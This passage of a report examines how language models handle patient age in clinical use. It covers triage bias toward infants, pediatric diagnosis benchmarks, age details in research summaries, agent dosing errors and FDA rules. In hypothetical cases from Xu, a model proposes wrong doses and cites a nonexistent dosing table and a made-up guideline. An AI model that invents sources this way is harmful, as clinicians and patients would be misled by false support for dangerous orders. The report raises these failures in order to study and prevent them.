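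Narang and colleagues note that language models scored higher in similar tests on adults, but the mix of pairs may explain part of that difference. If all ten combinations of ratings had been equally common, GPT-5-mini's accuracy in children would have been about 81%.

Accuracy was fairly steady, at 72% to 79%, when both children belonged to the same age group, but varied much more when they belonged to different groups. When one child was an infant under 1 and the other was an adolescent aged 12 to 17, the model was right 89% of the time if the infant was sicker but 52% of the time, barely better than chance, if the adolescent was.

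Age clearly affected the model's choices, in favor of the younger child. For a rough estimate of the size of this effect, suppose the model compares two noisy, normally distributed estimates of urgency and adds a fixed bonus for being an infant. An accuracy of 89% then corresponds to a lead of 1.23 standard deviations for the sicker child, and 52% to a lead of 0.05. Half the sum, 0.64, is the effect of urgency, and half the difference, 0.59, is the effect of age. Being an infant therefore counted for almost as much as being sicker in these pairs. The calculation assumes that the gaps in urgency were similar in both directions, but Narang and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for those gaps.

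Some preference for infants is sensible because they can deteriorate quickly. But the clinicians who assigned the ratings already knew the children's ages, and earlier research suggests that clinicians tend to overestimate urgency in younger children and underestimate it in older ones. The model favored younger children even more than the clinicians did, so a 15-year-old with a ruptured appendix could wait behind a baby with a cold.

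The study doesn't show why the model favored infants. The model may have learned from its training text that babies are fragile. It may also have applied adult standards to babies' vital signs. A hospital could distinguish these explanations by changing only the stated age in a set of notes, then changing only the vital signs, and comparing the model's choices.

When one child in a pair was later admitted and the other went home, the clinicians' ratings identified the admitted child in 91% of pairs and the model in 85%. Admission also depends on each hospital's practices, which a general-purpose model has no information about. For death within 30 days and for longer stays in intensive care, the model did at least as well as the ratings, although only 217 pairs involved a death.

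### Tests of pediatric knowledge and diagnosis

In a 2024 test, a version of ChatGPT got 83% of diagnoses wrong on difficult published cases involving children. This result does not show how current models perform on ordinary patients, but it is widely repeated as the error rate of language models in pediatric diagnosis, and *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026) still cites it as evidence of a weakness in pediatrics.

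Results on more typical cases were already much better that year. *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* (Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in August 2024 on 80 real cases from a children's hospital in Turin, Italy. For each case, models and doctors gave one main diagnosis and two alternatives, and earned up to one point.

| Who answered | Score out of 80 |
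|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 72.5 |
| Pediatric residents, final year (average) | 64.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.8 |
| Pediatric emergency doctors (average) | 60.9 |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 56.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.5 |
| Emergency medicine residents, final year (average) | 44.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.8 |

ChatGPT-4o did better than the specialists and beat the emergency medicine residents by a much larger margin. The comparison with residents may matter more in practice because, according to Narang and colleagues, about 85% of children who visit US emergency departments receive care without pediatric specialists. The range from 33.8 to 72.5 also shows that one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

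The test was easier than real work in some ways, because the researchers left out injuries and cases that depended mainly on laboratory tests or scans, and pediatricians had already selected and organized the relevant facts. But the doctors had to answer without the references and colleagues they would normally have.

Zhu, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?*, tested 12 models on exam questions and cases covering 211 childhood diseases. Qwen3-235B-A22B did best on questions with one correct option, scoring over 90% at the resident level and 88.75% at the senior doctor level. When several options could be correct, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose exactly the right set only 44% of the time. Many of its wrong answers were nearly right, since its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 0.87 out of 1.

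The models did less well on cases that unfolded in two stages, with new test results in the second. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 0.58 out of 1, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.48. These scores probably understate what the models could do, because the researchers switched off multi-step reasoning and told the models to answer briefly, but scored answers higher for covering every key point. The test had no matching questions about adults, so the results can't be used to tell whether the models are worse at children's medicine than at adults'.

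More information about the patient can help some models, but not all. In *Accuracy of large language models in generating differential diagnosis*, Jung, Phillipi and colleagues (2025) gave models written descriptions of 164 images from a pediatric radiology textbook. They first identified the patient only as a child, then added the child's age, sex and a sentence of history.

| Model | "Pediatric patient" only | With age, sex and history |
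|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 80.5% |
| ChatGPT-4V | 56.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.6% | 64.6% |

The table shows how often each model's main diagnosis was correct. The gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro could be due to chance, and its accuracy on bone and muscle cases fell from 73.5% to 61.8% when it had more information. The researchers added all the details at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from age. Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data.

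Very little research covers models in everyday use. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (Huang, Tse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies published by July 2025 that applied language models to children's real records. All 40 analyzed existing records, and none tested a model that doctors were using in routine work with children. Twenty-four studies (60%) didn't specify age groups within childhood, and only nine reported including children aged 5 or under. Only two did any subgroup analysis. Yet the reviewers say pediatric clinics increasingly use software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note.

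The newest model in any of these tests was GPT-5-mini. Larger and later models are more capable, so the low scores here don't show the best that the technology can do. Later models may still weigh age incorrectly, because a model with more medical knowledge can still rank a mildly ill baby above a seriously ill teenager.

### Age details in research summaries

Doctors also use language models to summarize research, and a summary that leaves out the participants' ages can make adult evidence seem to apply to everyone. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep age details, using 44 published reviews, each about children, adults under 60, or people aged 60 and over. Three models each summarized the abstracts of the studies behind each review. The team checked how many of the age details in the published review's abstract also appeared in the model's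 summary. They repeated the test with a prompt that stated the age group.

| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, age group stated | 87% | 62% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, age group stated | 89% | 93% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |
| Longformer, age group stated | 91% | 45% | 95% |

The models' summaries kept most age details about children and older adults, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. They did worst on adults, possibly because writers treat adults as the default and mention their age less prominently. For a doctor treating a child, a summary that drops "adults" is more dangerous than one that drops "children", because the doctor may apply adult evidence to the child, whereas dropping "children" may only lead the doctor to overlook useful evidence.

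Stating the age group improved Qwen2.5-14B's score for adults, lowered GPT-4.1 Nano's and did not change Longformer's. Each group had only 14 or 15 reviews, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The paper also reports how often each model invented age details, but some of Qwen's scores are hard to interpret because they exceed 1, which is impossible for a proportion.

For older adults, the results show only that these models can carry age details from one text to another. They don't show whether a model notices a dangerous combination of drugs, distinguishes a frail 80-year-old from a fit one, or recommends less treatment just because a patient is old. A hospital could test for the last problem by giving an assistant the same case twice, changing only the patient's age from 60 to 85. It could then add details about frailty and see whether the advice depends more on the patient's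 condition or age.

### Drafting a drug order for an infant

In Xu's hypothetical case, a language model recommends gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing, for a 6-month-old who weighs 7 kg and has a urinary infection and early kidney damage. The model identifies the age and weight correctly but proposes an adult-style fixed dose and cites a nonexistent dosing table to support it. An agent preparing such an order could go wrong at five points. For illustration, suppose the hospital's pediatric reference gives 5 mg per kg once a day, which is 35 mg before any adjustment for kidney function.

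1. The agent reads the age and weight. The record may contain a clinic weight of 15.4 pounds as well as today's 7 kg. If the agent takes 15.4 as kilograms, the dose becomes 77 mg. If it finds no weight and reads "6 months" as 6 years, it may assume about 20 kg and order 100 mg. The software should require a recent weight with a unit and compare it with a growth chart. A weight of 15.4 kg is about twice what is usual at 6 months.
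2. The agent works out the units. Adult prescriptions often state a fixed amount per dose, while children's references often give an amount per kilogram per day. An agent that confuses the two and schedules three doses a day would give 105 mg instead of 35 mg. Ordinary code should do the arithmetic, and the order should show both the single dose and the daily total.
3. The agent chooses a reference. A page written for adults might work through an example for a 70 kg patient and arrive at 350 mg, ten times too much. For anyone under 18, the agent should have access only to the hospital's pediatric reference, and the doctor should see the entry and the ages it covers.
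4. The agent runs a tool to check the kidneys. An adult-trained tool may report normal kidneys because the infant's creatinine, though high for that age, is within the adult range. The drug could then build up in the body. The tool should refuse to run on an infant, and the agent should pass that refusal to the doctor instead of making its own estimate.
5. The agent drafts the order. If the drug comes in a children's strength of 10 mg per mL and an adult strength of 40 mg per mL, 3.5 mL contains either 35 mg or 140 mg. The order should state the strength as well as the dose and volume, and a pharmacist should recalculate it from the original record.

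Many ordering systems check whether the dose per kilogram is within a safe range. This check would catch the 350 mg order, which is 50 mg per kg for a 7 kg infant, but it would miss the 77 mg order because it would use the same wrong weight and calculate exactly 5 mg per kg. Catching that error would require a separate check of the weight against the child's age.

The same approach works for some drugs in older adults. Xu's other main scenario concerns apixaban, which prevents blood clots, in an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL. The usual dose for an irregular heartbeat is 5 mg twice a day. It falls to 2.5 mg twice a day if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three, but the imagined model recommends 5 mg, and its output cites a made-up guideline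 in support.

A few lines of ordinary code could apply that rule without error, as long as they use the patient's current age. A 79-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has healthy kidneys meets one criterion and gets 5 mg. The correct dose halves on the patient's 80th birthday, although nothing else has changed, so an agent that renews prescriptions must recalculate the dose each time. The rule leaves out other factors that matter in old age, such as frailty and the patient's other drugs, so a pharmacist still needs to review the order.

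### What US rules cover

Some assistants for doctors can reach hospitals without any FDA review. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, explain that US law doesn't treat software as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

- it doesn't analyze medical images, signals or patterns
- it displays or analyzes medical information
- it makes recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
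- it lets those professionals independently review the basis for the recommendations.

None of the four criteria concerns the patient's age. An assistant that reads notes and suggests treatments could meet all four without having been tested on infants. An assistant that reads ECGs would fail the first criterion.

The FDA explained how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6 and replaced with a new version on January 29. The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The guidance doesn't define when only one option is appropriate, and this could easily depend on the patient's age. For example, a drug that is the only sensible choice for a 40-year-old may be one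 of several for a child.

The exemption has two limits that matter for children. First, software for urgent decisions may not qualify, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), so an emergency triage assistant may need FDA review. Second, the exemption covers only tools for professionals. According to the FDA's summary of the guidance, the agency's device policies still apply to device software for patients or caregivers, which would include a parent's dosing app if it meets the definition of a device.

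According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the guidance also recommends that labeling identify the patient population and describe how the developer validated the software. A hospital can ask for this information even when the product is exempt. But the recommendation isn't binding, and a label that gives the population only as "all patients" would be of little use to the hospital.

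Xu doubts that language models can meet the fourth criterion. A model's explanation is itself generated text, not a record of how it reached its answer, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. This objection is strongest when a doctor has only the model's explanation, and weaker when the software shows the entry from a pediatric drug reference, because the doctor can then check the dose without knowing how the model works.

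The FDA has started to consider separate rules for generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no rules and is not draft guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed grid that rates risk by how directly the software guides or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that orders drugs by itself would rank above one that answers questions. Age could affect the harm rating, since the same dosing error can do more harm to an infant than to an adult.

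The paper also suggests that developers of foundation models could voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA for device makers to cite. Such a file would be a good place to report how a model performed at different ages. The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. Covington says formal guidance could still be several steps away.

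Neither the FDA's announcement nor Covington's analysis identifies an FDA-authorized generative AI device. If a vendor says its assistant is authorized, the hospital should ask for the FDA record and check which functions and ages it covers, because authorization for one function wouldn't extend to everything the assistant can be used for.

Age limits on consumer assistants apply to the user, who may not be the patient. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, with a parent's permission if under 18, and Anthropic's required them to be at least 18. A 35-year-old parent meets both limits and can ask about a newborn. The terms also set no upper limit, so they don't identify a frail 90-year-old who asks about a new drug.

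### Does broad training close the age gap?

General-purpose models may have less trouble with age than single-task models trained on adults. Their training text includes pediatric textbooks and guidelines, so they have at least some information about every age. They can also use a stated age, which a model trained only on adult X-rays can't. ChatGPT-4o's results in Turin support this view, as does GPT-5-mini's fairly steady accuracy when both children were in the same age group.

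The opposing argument is that a model's breadth hides its weak points. A hospital knows that software labeled "18 and over" is off-label for a toddler, but a fluent answer about a toddler comes with no such warning. Researchers have seldom looked for these weak points. Only two of the 40 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed analyzed subgroups, so most would have missed GPT-5-mini's preference for infants if other models shared it. Narang and colleagues would also have missed it if they had reported only the overall accuracy of 73%.

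The better models have a good deal of knowledge about children's medicine, and some did as well as specialists on written cases two years ago. But a model with this knowledge may still not give age the right weight in a decision, and the only large test of that found a serious error. Stating the patient's age is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well.

A direct test would give the same model matched cases in children, adults and older adults, with similar difficulty and the same scoring. None of the studies above did this, so they don't show whether a given model performs differently across these age groups, or by how much.

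### Conditions for using an assistant or agent

A hospital doesn't need to wait for that test, but it should limit an assistant to tasks where someone would catch a mistake about age. Before turning one on, it could require the following:

- The software obtains the patient's age, with its unit, from the record. For drug doses, it also obtains a recent weight. If either is missing or implausible, it asks and doesn't guess.
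- Ordinary code calculates doses and applies fixed rules such as the one for apixaban.
- Every treatment recommendation shows its source and the ages of the patients that the source covers.
- Each tool that an agent can run checks the patient's age itself, so the agent can't use an adult-only tool on a child by mistake.
- The hospital has tested the exact model, instructions and references on its own cases in each age band. If the software ranks patients, the test includes pairs of different ages.
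- A named clinician approves every order, and the system records the age, weight, source and tool results behind it.

The last condition is weaker than it looks, because busy people tend to accept fluent recommendations. Xu illustrates this with an imagined clinic whose staff accept 99% of a chatbot's "low-risk" ratings. Hospitals should track how often clinicians change the software's output in each age band. They could also add a few test cases with known errors, such as an infant's weight in the wrong unit, and count how many the reviewers catch.

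In the safest early uses, the model can prompt staff to give a patient more attention but not less. Narang and colleagues suggest running a model in the background of a waiting room to flag patients whose condition may have changed. If it could only move patients up for a nurse to recheck, the nurses' own ranking would still protect a sick adolescent whom the model failed to flag. But if it mostly flagged infants, adolescents could still wait longer, so the hospital should compare waiting times by age.

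The hospital also needs to know when the underlying model changes. The company that sells an assistant often relies on another company's model, and an update to that model can alter the assistant's answers without changing the product's name or screen. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to such updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls. A hospital can use its own contract to require advance notice of each new version, the option to stay on the old one for a time, and a repeat of the age-band tests before staff rely on the new one.
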